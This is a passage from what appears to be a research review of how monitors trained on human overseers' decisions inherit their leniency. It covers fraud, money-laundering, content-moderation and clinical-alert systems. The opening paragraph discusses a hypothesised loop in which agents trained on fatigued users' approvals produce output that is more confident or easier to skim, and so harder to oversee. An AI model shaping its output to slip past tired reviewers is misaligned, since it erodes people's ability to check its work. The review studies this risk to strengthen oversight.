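Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop in which people's attention declines and training on the resulting approvals makes agents harder to oversee, but they don't measure it. They cite research suggesting that attention and critical thinking decline with extended use of automated systems, which supports only the first step. They suggest investigating the second by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue.

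## Fraud and money-laundering detection

Banks screen for card fraud and money laundering in much the same way, with a model scoring transactions and people reviewing the riskiest. Banks learn about many mistaken card approvals because cardholders dispute charges they don't recognize, but nobody complains about laundered money. Car insurance is closer to money laundering in this respect. An insurer can sometimes prove that a claim is fraudulent, but a customer who got away with fraud won't report it.

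### Two sets of labels for card payments

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on one that their industrial partner uses. When a customer tries to pay, the system first runs checks such as those on the PIN and balance. Fixed rules then block clearly fraudulent payments, and the bank authorizes the rest. After authorization, a learned monitor scores each payment using features such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase. Investigators receive the riskiest payments as alerts and phone the cardholders about them. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied a system that was limited to 100 alerts a day and monitored payments of which about 0.2 percent were fraudulent.

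The investigators label each alerted payment fraudulent or genuine. If it is fraudulent, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments, which produces more labels. These labels, known as feedback, arrive in time to retrain the model that evening. Labels for other payments take much longer. A cardholder may dispute a payment weeks later, which can lead to a chargeback, in which the merchant has to return the money. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank labels it genuine.

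Feedback is recent, but it covers only payments that already looked risky. The delayed labels cover nearly everything, but they are out of date when criminals change their methods. If a bank pooled the two, the few rows of feedback would have little influence. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train a separate model on each set of labels and combine the predictions. In the version that Carcillo and colleagues use, the final score is a weighted average:

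score = *w* × (delayed model's score) + (1 − *w*) × (feedback model's score).

Suppose criminals started using a new trick this week and investigators have confirmed several cases. The feedback model might score a similar payment at 0.8, while the delayed model, whose data end a month ago, scores it at 0.1. With *w* = 0.5, the combined score is 0.45, which may be high enough to place the payment among the day's 100 alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested their approach on more than 75 million online payments made over three years and found it particularly effective.

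Separate models can also limit the effect of lenient investigators. If investigators wrongly clear a certain kind of payment, the feedback model soon learns to pass it, but the delayed model can still learn from cardholders' disputes. Every alerted payment appears again in the delayed data, where a dispute can correct the investigator's label if the bank lets the later label replace the earlier one. The protection is weaker if the bank gives the feedback model most of the weight.

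### What chargebacks correct

Suppose a bank's card payments include 2,000 frauds. The monitor flags 600 of them, and investigators confirm 500 and wrongly clear 100. If the bank used only the investigators' labels and treated all other payments as genuine, 1,500 frauds, or 75 percent, would be labeled genuine in the training data. If cardholders dispute 90 percent of those 1,500 and the bank corrects the labels, only 150 frauds, or 7.5 percent of the original 2,000, stay mislabeled.

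Those 150 are unlikely to be a random selection. Cardholders may overlook small charges, or charges from a shop with a familiar name. If so, the monitor could inherit a tolerance for small frauds from inattentive customers, even if every investigator is strict.

Chargebacks can reveal fraud only in payments that go through. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system, the monitor scores payments that the bank has already authorized, so a flag doesn't prevent the cardholder from later confirming or disputing the charge. Many online merchants instead use their models to reject payments. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who work at Booking.com, point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that a merchant can then only suspect that the rejected payment was fraudulent. Some companies approve a small share of payments regardless of the score to learn whether they are fraudulent,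 but this lets some fraud through.

In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, a 2018 paper from Microsoft, Mao, Liu and colleagues compare the labels available to such merchants. They regard rejections by human reviewers as strong evidence of fraud, though they acknowledge that reviewers' decisions can be subjective. They do not claim that approvals are strong evidence of legitimacy. Tax and colleagues warn that investigators may overlook fraud because it is well hidden or they lack time.

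| Source of the label | Usual delay | How it can mislead a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Minutes to days | Fraud the reviewer overlooks counts as genuine |
| Chargeback | Weeks to months | A customer may dispute a genuine payment |
| No dispute | Often about a month | Fraud the cardholder overlooks counts as genuine |
| Automatic rejection | Almost none | A genuine payment may count as fraud |

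If a merchant treats automatic rejections as confirmed frauds, its monitor can grow stricter with each retraining, as in Adam and colleagues' intensive care simulations. Mao and colleagues advise using these labels with care. Complaints from wrongly rejected customers can correct some of the labels, but other customers will shop elsewhere instead of complaining.

### Money laundering, where reports serve as the truth

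Banks have no equivalent of a chargeback for money laundering, so "suspicious" in their data usually means that an investigator judged the activity suspicious. Eddin and colleagues reported a recall, or catch rate, of over 90 percent at a 20 percent false positive rate. That recall therefore measures agreement with the bank's investigators.

Past decisions affect the model's scores in a second way, through features added to reach that figure. A first version, which used only each account's own history, had a recall of close to 80 percent. The researchers then added features describing how near an account was to others already known to be illicit. To calculate these, a program starts at the account and follows randomly chosen transfers until it reaches an illicit account or can go no further. It repeats this 50 times and records, among other things, how often it reached an illicit account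 and how many steps it took. These features raised recall by 13.4 percentage points.

So if an analyst closed the alert on the hypothetical import firm, the closure would add a misleading label. It would also make the companies the firm trades with look safer, because the program would not count the firm as illicit when scoring them.

Some of the improvement may reflect how investigators work. If they tend to report accounts linked to ones they have already reported, a model can predict their reports from those links, whether or not the linked accounts are involved in crime. The researchers' labeling may have strengthened this pattern. They marked both accounts in a reported transfer as suspicious on the day of the transfer, so suspicious accounts came in connected pairs.

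The 13.4-point gain also assumed that every label was available the next day, although investigations take much longer. When the researchers assumed a seven-day delay and filled in the missing labels with an earlier model's predictions, the gain was at most 6.4 points. Features that only counted the counterparties of an account and its neighbors added 11.6 points without using any labels. A bank worried about inherited tolerance might prefer these features, since a lenient closure can't alter them.

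In a further test, however, the researchers used each transfer's label to set how long it stayed in the network used to count counterparties. The model did best when legitimate transfers stayed for one day, and it gained little from keeping suspicious ones longer than about 30 days. Removing transfers this way means the system needs fewer resources to run, but a transfer that an analyst wrongly cleared would disappear from the network almost immediately and could not help expose a later suspicious one.

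A monitor might inherit tolerance even if it was never trained on the bank's decisions. The system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* gives a language model a file of evidence on each alert, which can include notes on similar past cases and how analysts resolved them. A model that reads that analysts closed ten alerts like the import firm's may well recommend closing the eleventh. But the file also contains the bank's policies, and the model must separate evidence that supports its recommendation from evidence that contradicts it, so it could notice that the closures conflict with those policies.

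The system also checks whether a recommendation changes when a key fact is changed, such as when a link to a high-risk business partner is removed. A bank could remove past closures from the file in the same way and see whether the model then recommends escalation. The paper's experiments used only synthetic data, so they don't show how the system would respond to a real bank's history of lenient decisions. In those experiments, 98 percent of the model's citations were valid, but a citation of a real, lenient closure would presumably count as valid too.

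### A bank that monitored too little

Weak monitoring can last for years. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to break US anti-money-laundering law and launder money. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank had left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

The case only partly resembles the normalization that Vaughan found at NASA. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly warned about the monitoring, and executives had held down spending on it, so the bank can't have thought that everything was in order. The main problem was that most transactions never raised an alert for anyone to judge, so the case shows how much of a bank's data can go unreviewed, but it isn't evidence that a model copied lenient analysts. If a developer had trained a monitor on data from those years and labeled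 every unreviewed transaction acceptable, far more of the labels would have resulted from the lack of monitoring than from analysts' decisions.

### Estimating the fraud that insurers miss

Insurers have tried to estimate hidden fraud from their own records. A 2002 study by Manuel Artís, Mercedes Ayuso and Montserrat Guillén allowed for the possibility that some claims recorded as honest were fraudulent. *El frau a l'assegurança d'automòbil* (Ayuso and Guillén, 2003) explains the method and results in Catalan.

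The data were 1,995 car insurance claims from Spain between 1993 and 1996. The insurer had proved fraud in 997 of them and recorded the other 998 as honest. Fraud is much rarer than this in practice, but a sample with few frauds would have revealed little about them. The study assumed that the chance of a claim carrying the label "fraud" was

(1 − *γ*) × *F*(*x*),

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that a claim with features *x* is really fraudulent, and *γ* is the share of frauds that the insurer records as honest. This is the label formula for uniform leniency, with *γ* as the tolerance rate. The false alarm rate is zero because, the researchers reasoned, an insurer can't detect a fraud that never happened. They estimated *γ* at 4.7 percent, the source of the often repeated figure of 5 percent.

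No one had audited the honest claims, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of *F*. The researchers used a logistic curve, which approaches 1 as warning signs accumulate. These signs included an accident late at night, a family connection between the drivers, and a delay of more than seven days in reporting. If the insurer recognized every fraud, almost all claims with the worst combinations of signs would be labeled "fraud". If the share levels off at about 95 percent, the model counts the gap as missed fraud and applies the same 5 percent miss rate to every other kind of fraud.

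The evidence for any missed fraud was also weak. In one test, the 4.7 percent differed significantly from zero (*p* = 0.043). But allowing for missed fraud raised the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −1,022.4 to −1,021.3. That improvement would not be significant at the 5 percent level in a likelihood-ratio test.

### Five percent of what?

*Fraud Detection Using a Multinomial Logit Model With Missing Information* (Caudill, Ayuso and Guillen, 2005) describes the result as 5 percent of fraudulent claims going undetected, which matches the formula. Ayuso and Guillén instead describe it as 4.7 percent of the claims the insurer believed to be honest being fraudulent. The two readings give nearly the same number of hidden frauds in the sample. If 4.7 percent of all frauds are hidden, the 997 proven frauds imply about 49 hidden ones, while 4.7 percent of the 998 supposedly honest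 claims is 47.

The readings can be very different among all of an insurer's claims. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 claims and has proved 1,000 of them fraudulent, and the study's honest claims were a random selection from the other 99,000. If 49 of every 998 hide a fraud, about 4,900 of the 99,000 do, and the insurer would be missing 4,900 of 5,900 frauds, or 83 percent. The estimate did not adjust for the large share of proven frauds in the sample, so it can't be taken as an insurer's real tolerance rate.

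The calculation also depends heavily on how the insurer selected the honest claims. Ayuso and Guillén say the insurer had confirmed either fraud or its absence in each file. If it looked into those 998 honest claims with particular care, they may not represent the claims it paid without question.

### What hidden fraud is assumed to look like

Caudill and colleagues fitted a different model to the same Spanish data to identify which claims were probably misclassified. *Fraud detection by a multinomial model* (Andersson, Olden and Rusina, 2020) explains that this model divides the claims recorded as honest into two unobserved groups, honest and fraudulent. The EM algorithm separates them by estimating the chance that each claim recorded as honest is fraudulent, then refitting the model using those chances in place of the missing labels. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

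The method uses the frauds that the insurer detected to estimate what hidden fraud looks like. This assumes that the two have features in common, which Andersson and colleagues call "commonality". They studied when the method works by using simulations, where the designer knows which claims are fraudulent.

The assumption is reasonable if investigators miss frauds through haste or bad luck, but it fails if they are consistently lenient toward certain kinds of claims. Suppose investigators never question repair bills from a certain chain of garages. No detected fraud involves the chain, so its inflated bills resemble honest claims, and the model classifies them as honest. The model finds less of a type of fraud the more completely investigators tolerate it. Ayuso and Guillén acknowledge a similar limit for frauds so unusual that even a careful investigation would struggle to find them.

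Random investigations avoid the assumption, and Ayuso and Guillén recommend keeping some for claims that show no warning signs. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show why an insurer shouldn't investigate only the claims with the highest scores, even if its investigators never make a mistake. In their simulation, a claim has two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and each with a true weight of 1 in determining the chance of fraud. The insurer initially believes the weights are 2 and 1. It then repeatedly investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, which always has both features at the maximum.

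Investigating such claims reveals the sum of the two weights but not the individual weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results just as well as the true weights of 1 and 1. After 1,000 investigations, the insurer's model still had the wrong weights, and further investigations of the claims it selected could not correct them. With weights like 1.5 and 0.5, it would underrate claims in which only the second feature was high. When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be selected, the model learned the true weights. A monitor can therefore be lenient even if the people whose decisions it learned from were not, because the insurer may not investigate the kinds of claims its model underrates.

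### Has anyone measured drift?

Criminals can increase the share of fraud that gets through even if the overseers and the monitor stay the same. Tax and colleagues say that fraudsters tend to increase attacks that succeed and reduce those that companies detect. Suppose a company misses 10 percent of one kind of fraud and 90 percent of another. If the two are equally common, it misses 50 percent overall. If criminals shift until the second kind makes up 80 percent of fraud, it misses 74 percent. Testing successive monitors on a fixed audit sample would show that this increase didn't come from retraining.

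A monitor's strictness can also change between retrainings. Mao and colleagues give their model recent fraud rates, calculated over a short and a long period, so that it can respond quickly when criminals change their methods. It outperformed a static model trained on the same data. But if reviewers start approving a kind of fraudulent payment, its recorded fraud rate falls, and the model's scores for such payments may fall with it. Late chargebacks can also lower scores, because recent fraud rates look lower than they are until the disputes arrive.

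These fields give more reason to expect inheritance than direct evidence of how much occurs. Inheritance seems most likely in money-laundering detection, where both the labels and the tests come from investigators' decisions. Even there, the monitor could inherit excessive caution instead of leniency, and the bank would have trouble telling which without outcome data.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues and Mao and colleagues study "concept drift", by which they mean changes over time in how customers and criminals behave. They judge their models against labels from the same reviewers and cardholders. A model could adapt well by that measure while becoming more tolerant. None of these studies compares successive versions of a monitor on one set of independently audited cases, so they don't show whether retraining makes fraud monitors more lenient.

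## Content moderation

Outsiders can judge for themselves the comments that moderators leave up on a public website, unlike a bank's closed alerts, which are confidential. Researchers have done this on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules.

### What Reddit's moderators left up

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied comments on 97 of the most popular subreddits. They looked for violations of eight norms that most of these communities share, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and links to pornography. They estimated that moderators removed 4.86 percent of violating comments between May 2016 and March 2017, and 10.54 percent in the last three weeks of December 2020. That implies tolerance rates of about 95 and 89 percent, but only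 if comments that no moderator read count as tolerated. Moderators often look at a comment only after a user reports it, and the data don't show which comments they saw and left up.

Moderators were more lenient toward some kinds of violations than others. In the earlier period, they removed 35 percent of the violations that linked to pornography and 26 percent of those that abused moderators, but only about 4 percent of inflammatory political claims and of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Some of this difference may come from software, since a simple filter can recognize a link to a pornographic site. Some subreddits also allow comments that others forbid, but this explains only part of the leniency. When the researchers left out subreddits devoted to politics or sexual content, 5.26 percent of the comments that remained online broke a norm, compared with 6.25 percent overall.

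To find the violations, Park and colleagues trained a classifier for each subreddit on equal numbers of comments its moderators had removed and comments they had left up. They ran all 97 classifiers on a random sample of comments still online and flagged any comment that at least 80 of them would have removed. Crowd workers who had passed a test then judged a sample of the flagged comments, three workers to each comment, without knowing that an algorithm had chosen them. The workers confirmed about one in five as violations.

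One of the researchers also read comments that fewer than 80 classifiers had flagged, and found that about 1 percent were violations. Recall, the share of violations caught, was lower than the 0.99 that the paper derives from this result. In the subreddit r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 250 of every 1,000 comments, and about 50 of those were violations. If 1 percent of the other 750 were violations, the classifiers missed 7 or 8 of about 58, for a recall of 87 percent. The published estimates of how common violations are already account for these misses.

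### Why a lenient log trained a useful model

Classifiers trained on such lenient decisions can find violations that moderators missed if the training data contains equal numbers of removed and retained comments. Suppose that 6,500 of 100,000 comments are violations, and moderators remove 5 percent of them, or 325, and nothing else. A model trained on the whole log gives even an unmistakable violation a score of about 0.05, so it flags nothing at a cutoff of 0.5. Now suppose a developer trains it on the 325 removed comments and a random sample of 325 others, about 20 of which are violations. This set contains about 345 violations, 325 of them labeled "removed", so the model gives an unmistakable violation a score of about 0.94 and flags it.

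Balancing the data in this way leaves the ranking of comments unchanged and has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a model trained on balanced data flags any comment that moderators were more likely to remove than the average comment. It would usually flag even the slurs, because moderators removed about 4 percent of them and a far smaller share of harmless comments. The hypothetical bank could not use balancing to get the import firm's alerts flagged, because its analysts escalated 3 percent of them, the same share they escalated overall.

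The drawback is that the model raises many false alarms, so the researchers needed people to check the flags. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), another study of Reddit, warns that balanced data differ sharply from the site, where moderators typically remove only about 5 percent of comments. A platform that let such a model delete comments automatically would lose many acceptable ones.

The method would also miss any kind of abuse that moderators everywhere tolerated. The eight norms come from an earlier analysis of comments that moderators had removed, so such abuse would not appear on the list, and the crowd workers would have had no reason to mark it as a violation.

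### What a second look at Reddit found

*Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka et al., 2023) collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits, where moderators removed between 0 and 21.74 percent of comments. The researchers tested a model trained on moderators' decisions and models trained to recognize offensive language on 1,000 English comments that moderators had removed and 1,000 they had left up. Both methods flagged 43 of the comments left up. The researchers considered most of these highly offensive and thought moderators should have removed them. Here too, a model trained on moderators' decisions found violations that moderators had let stand, although this check could not reveal violations that both methods missed.

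The same model also passed about half of the comments that moderators had removed. Most of these were not offensive but broke other rules, such as bans on self-promotion or straying from the topic. Such rules vary between subreddits, and the model was given neither the rules nor the rest of the conversation. It therefore did not inherit its leniency toward these comments from the moderators, who had removed them.

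Some apparent mistakes are disagreements between moderators. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that at least two moderators made opposing judgments in one of every seven moderation decisions on Reddit. A model trained on either judgment alone would learn one moderator's standard as if it were the community's.

### Newspapers that blocked more each year

Reddit's moderators removed a larger share of violations in 2020 than in 2016, and newspaper archives show a similar trend over a longer period. For *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources* (2020), Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues collected more than 60 million reader comments from the Croatian newspapers *24sata* and *Večernji List* and the Estonian weekly *Eesti Ekspress*. Each comment is labeled with whether moderators blocked it, and the Croatian papers also recorded which rule each blocked comment broke.

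The table gives the share of comments blocked each year. Two columns, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, leave out blocks under a single rule. The rule left out for *24sata* bans advertising, spam and off-topic comments, and the one for *Večernji List* bans using several accounts. The data for 2019 cover only part of the year.

| Year | *24sata* | *24sata*, without spam rule | *Večernji List* | *Večernji List*, without accounts rule | *Ekspress* |
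|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| 2016 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| 2017 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| 2018 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| 2019 | 7.8% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 6.8% | 12.2% |

Over the whole archive, blocking rates rose at all three newspapers. *Ekspress* blocked 4.5 percent of comments in 2009, and its rate peaked in 2016. Shekhar and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the newspapers paid more attention to moderation and enforced their policies more strictly. The rates didn't follow the number of comments, as they might have if many more trolls had arrived.

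Separating the blocks by rule complicates this explanation. At *24sata*, about two-thirds of the increase from 2016 to 2019 came from the spam rule, and spammers may simply have become more active. At *Večernji List*, the blocking rate fell after 2017 if blocks for having several accounts are excluded. Moderators recorded only one rule per block, so some of those excluded comments may have broken other rules too. But more than half of the newspaper's blocks in 2019 were for having several accounts, which a model can't detect from the text alone. The clearest sign of stricter judgment is at *24sata*, where blocks for everything except spam and off-topic comments rose from 2.3 to 4.0 percent, though commenters may also have become ruder.

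Blocked comments at *24sata* rose from 724 in 2015 to 98,487 in 2016, too sudden a jump to reflect a gradual change in anyone's judgment. The newspaper probably introduced a new procedure or began to record blocks differently. Either way, a monitor trained on the earlier data would see almost every comment labeled acceptable. About 57 percent of *24sata*'s 21.5 million comments date from before 2016. If moderators have since blocked every comment of some kind, and that kind was equally common throughout, a model trained on the full archive would give such comments about a 0.43 probability of being blocked and let them pass at a cutoff of 0.5. Shekhar and colleagues expected the older data to contain many such mislabeled violations, so they trained their models only on comments from 2019.

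### Lag and drift

A model trained on the full archive would be lenient because it had learned a standard its overseers no longer applied. This lag can look like drift, but new data affects the two differently.

Suppose moderators catch 40 percent of violations in one year, 60 percent in the next and 80 percent in the third. If a newspaper trains a monitor on all three years and tunes it to flag violations at the logged rate, the monitor catches 60 percent. If the moderators still catch 80 percent in the fourth year, retraining on all four years raises the monitor's catch rate to 65 percent, while retraining on the latest year alone raises it to 80 percent. With drift, the catch rate would fall at each retraining even though the moderators' standard stayed the same. Lag can also make a monitor stricter than the moderators, if they have become more lenient since making the decisions it was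 trained on.

The remedy for lag is to discard old data, but this made the decline faster in the simulations of feedback loops described earlier. A newspaper whose moderators read only the comments that its monitor flags could face both problems at once. Dropping the old labels would remove an outdated standard, but also the last decisions that the monitor hadn't influenced.

Shekhar and colleagues trained a model on *24sata*'s 2019 comments and compared its flags with moderators' decisions from 2016 to 2019. The model flagged 19 percent of the comments that moderators had allowed in 2019, 22 percent of those allowed in 2018, 24 percent in 2017 and 28 percent in 2016. It also caught 73 percent of the comments blocked in 2016, compared with 67 percent in 2019. If only vocabulary had changed, the model would probably have missed more of the older blocked comments. The results are consistent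 with moderators in 2016 allowing comments they would later have blocked, although the mix of violations also changed between years.

### When moderators judged the same comments again

The researchers also sent about 350 comments back to *24sata*'s moderators. In each case, their best model had disagreed with the original decision.

| Original decision | Model's prediction | Comments | Moderators changed the decision |
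|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Block | 101 | 19 (19%) |
| Blocked | Allow | 244 | 120 (49%) |

The moderators reversed blocks far more often than approvals, but the newspaper allows many more comments than it blocks, so mistaken approvals could still outnumber mistaken blocks. In the researchers' 2019 test data, the model flagged about 12,900 allowed comments and passed about 2,100 blocked ones. If the moderators had reversed these decisions at the same rates, they would have blocked about 2,400 of the allowed comments and allowed about 1,000 of the blocked ones. Judged by the moderators' second opinion, the labels would then be too lenient more often than too strict, even in the year when the newspaper blocked most.

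This estimate assumes that the returned comments were typical of the model's disagreements. It also leaves out every comment on which the model and the original moderator agreed, including any violations the model had learned to tolerate. The second opinions were also inconsistent with the first, as moderators cited a different rule for 81 of the 124 comments they blocked again.

A later study shows how a model can catch a comment of a kind that moderators usually block but occasionally miss. In *Not All Comments are Equal*, Zosa, Shekhar and colleagues (2021) trained models on *24sata* comments from 2018 and tested them on comments from 2019. Two of the models flagged a comment that moderators had left up, an advertisement for online work from home with a boast of earning $24,857 in the first month. The number 24857 is among the 100 words that Shekhar and colleagues found most typical of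 blocked comments in 2019, so moderators had evidently blocked other copies of the advertisement and missed this one by accident.

### Changing language

A monitor can also become outdated because commenters write about new topics. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) studied 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's professional moderators check every comment before publication, so the dataset has no unread comments that a developer might mistake for approved ones. The moderators rejected about 6.5 percent of the comments.

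The researchers distinguish a change in what moderators reject from a change in what people write. To measure how quickly a model goes out of date, they trained one model on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They then tested both on comments from the last eight months that neither had been trained on. The first model had an F1 score of 0.590, and the second had 0.632. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. The gap widened during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by June 2020 the scores were 0.473 and 0.572. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in comments from March and April 2020.

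Justen and colleagues think changing language is the more likely cause, but nobody judged the comments again, so the moderators' standard may have shifted too. The F1 score doesn't show whether the outdated model let more abuse through or flagged more harmless comments.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided the data into four-month periods, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. Models did much worse on later comments than on comments from their own period, but little or no worse on earlier ones. The researchers suggest this is because news coverage builds on older stories, which keeps the old vocabulary in use. The result gives some support to the idea that *24sata*'s standard really changed, because the model trained there on 2019 comments did worse on earlier years. The comparison is loose, since the German data cover less than two years.

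### Language models as labelers

Platforms could avoid inheriting moderators' past tolerance by giving a language model the written rules and asking it to judge each comment. Many platforms have relied on Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity and will shut down at the end of 2026. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how platforms are turning to language models that interpret a policy as they read each post. Chance and Chang tested such models on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and concluded that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the contextual judgment needed to correct the models' mistakes.

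*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Both the models and human annotators flagged some posts that Bluesky's moderation service had not acted on, and the annotators judged some of the posts it had acted on to be safe. With more detailed rules, the models flagged fewer posts and agreed more closely with the annotators. A short rule may therefore produce a stricter monitor than its writers intended, much as literal descriptions produced stricter labels than judgments did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment.

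*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The raters were crowd workers, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. 7.6 percent of the comments met that threshold. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, given the same question and definitions, called 22 percent toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 called 27 percent of a sample toxic. A platform that replaced its raters with either model would apply a much stricter standard overall.

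Haiku's extra strictness was greater for comments that used "you" more often. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively. To test whether the words themselves caused the difference, the researchers replaced "you" with "they". Haiku called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

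The pattern also held for comments in which no rater had found anything wrong. Haiku flagged 8 percent of those without "you" and 43 percent of those with four or more uses of the word, though it may have detected subtle rudeness that the raters missed.

Haiku was also lenient by the raters' standard. On the sample, it missed 35 percent of the comments they considered toxic, even though it flagged three times as many comments as they did. Raising the cutoff to reduce false alarms doesn't restore the raters' standard. When the researchers had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the raters had, it still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words about five times as often as those with none. Because the totals were equal, each non-toxic comment it flagged meant it missed a toxic one.

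Replies deeper in a conversation address someone more often, and Haiku was biased toward labeling such comments toxic. Its labels therefore made toxicity appear to rise with each level of reply, while the raters' labels showed a slight fall. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise larger. Yue and Vance did not train a monitor on these labels, but one trained on them could easily learn the same bias, because the word "you" is simple to recognize.

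## Clinical alerts and decision support

Most of the monitors described so far learned from decisions that people made for other reasons. Researchers have trained hospital models specifically to predict which safety alerts doctors will override, so that the software can stop showing those alerts. Such a model silences an alert because doctors ignored it in the past, whether or not they were right to.

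### How a drug alert fires

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against a database of rules about doses, allergies, pregnancy and drug interactions. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) gives an example from India. Dytor Plus contains torasemide and spironolactone, and spironolactone interacts with telmisartan, the drug in Telsar. Prescribing the two products together therefore triggers an alert, although nothing in their names suggests a problem. Some systems open a window that blocks the order until the doctor responds, while others add a line of text that the doctor can ignore.

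The alert rules are often crude. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied a year of allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Only 9.7 percent involved the exact drug listed as an allergen in the patient's record. The others involved a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. So an alert doesn't establish that an order breaks the written standard, and an override, which in this setting lets the order through, is often the right decision. Tolerance here means overriding alerts for orders that the doctor should have changed.

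### What counts as an override

When an alert blocks the order, the log records which button the doctor clicked, but when the doctor can ignore the alert, researchers have to infer the response from what happened to the order. Three studies did this at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, which displays alerts as text below the order. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, counted an interaction alert as overridden if the doctor ordered both drugs, and a dose alert if the doctor left the dose unchanged. Their program's results agreed 95 percent of the time with those of clinicians who read the charts.

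Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, used a wider definition of an override, which included cases where the doctor withdrew the order but gave the same patient the same prescription within 48 hours. Of the 382 alerts they examined, the log listed 200 as overridden and 182 as not. Under the wider definition, 355 were overridden, including at least 155 of the 182 that the log listed as not overridden. A model trained on the log would have learned that doctors heeded those 155 alerts, so it would keep showing alerts that doctors ignore, which is the opposite of inherited tolerance.

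An override also doesn't show why someone dismissed the alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, because a nurse or doctor may be dismissing a duplicate message or a known exception. The reasons doctors enter for their overrides don't help much. In Alabama, the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

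### How often doctors override

In the Seoul emergency department, 611 doctors received 102,887 alerts over 18 months and overrode 63.8 percent of them. Yoo and colleagues broke down the override rate by the doctor's seniority and how urgently the patient needed care.

| Group | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 93,022 | 64.2% |
| Fellows | 8,174 | 61.1% |
| Faculty | 1,691 | 55.9% |
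| Most severe patients (level 1) | 1,597 | 57.1% |
| Middle level (level 3) | 45,759 | 62.4% |
| Least severe patients (level 5) | 5,375 | 68.6% |

The senior doctors overrode alerts least often, although many people assume that experienced doctors override more because they already know what the alert tells them. Residents received 90 percent of the alerts, so a model trained on this log would mostly learn the habits of the least experienced doctors. The doctors seem to have considered the patient, since they overrode fewer alerts for the sickest people.

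Other hospitals report much higher rates. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which doctors overrode 90 to 96 percent of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts, and that they received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9 percent of allergy alerts, including 98.5 percent of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. A model that predicted an override for all these allergy alerts would be 98.9 percent accurate, but using it to filter them would silence every one.

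Researchers sometimes use the share of alerts that doctors override to estimate the share that are false. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), for example, assumes the two shares are close when it compares its own system with drug alerts. They were almost identical in the Seoul sample, where doctors overrode 92.9 percent of the alerts and reviewers judged 92.7 percent irrelevant. But the overridden alerts included 15 of the 28 that reviewers judged relevant.

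### A measured rise in overrides

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tracked override rates across the whole Seoul hospital between July 2016 and December 2017. The data covered 2,706,395 alerts and 993 doctors, who overrode 61.9 percent of the alerts. A regression designed to detect a change in a trend's slope found one at month 12, after which overrides rose faster. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. For the middle half of doctors, the increase was between 1.5 and 9.3 points.

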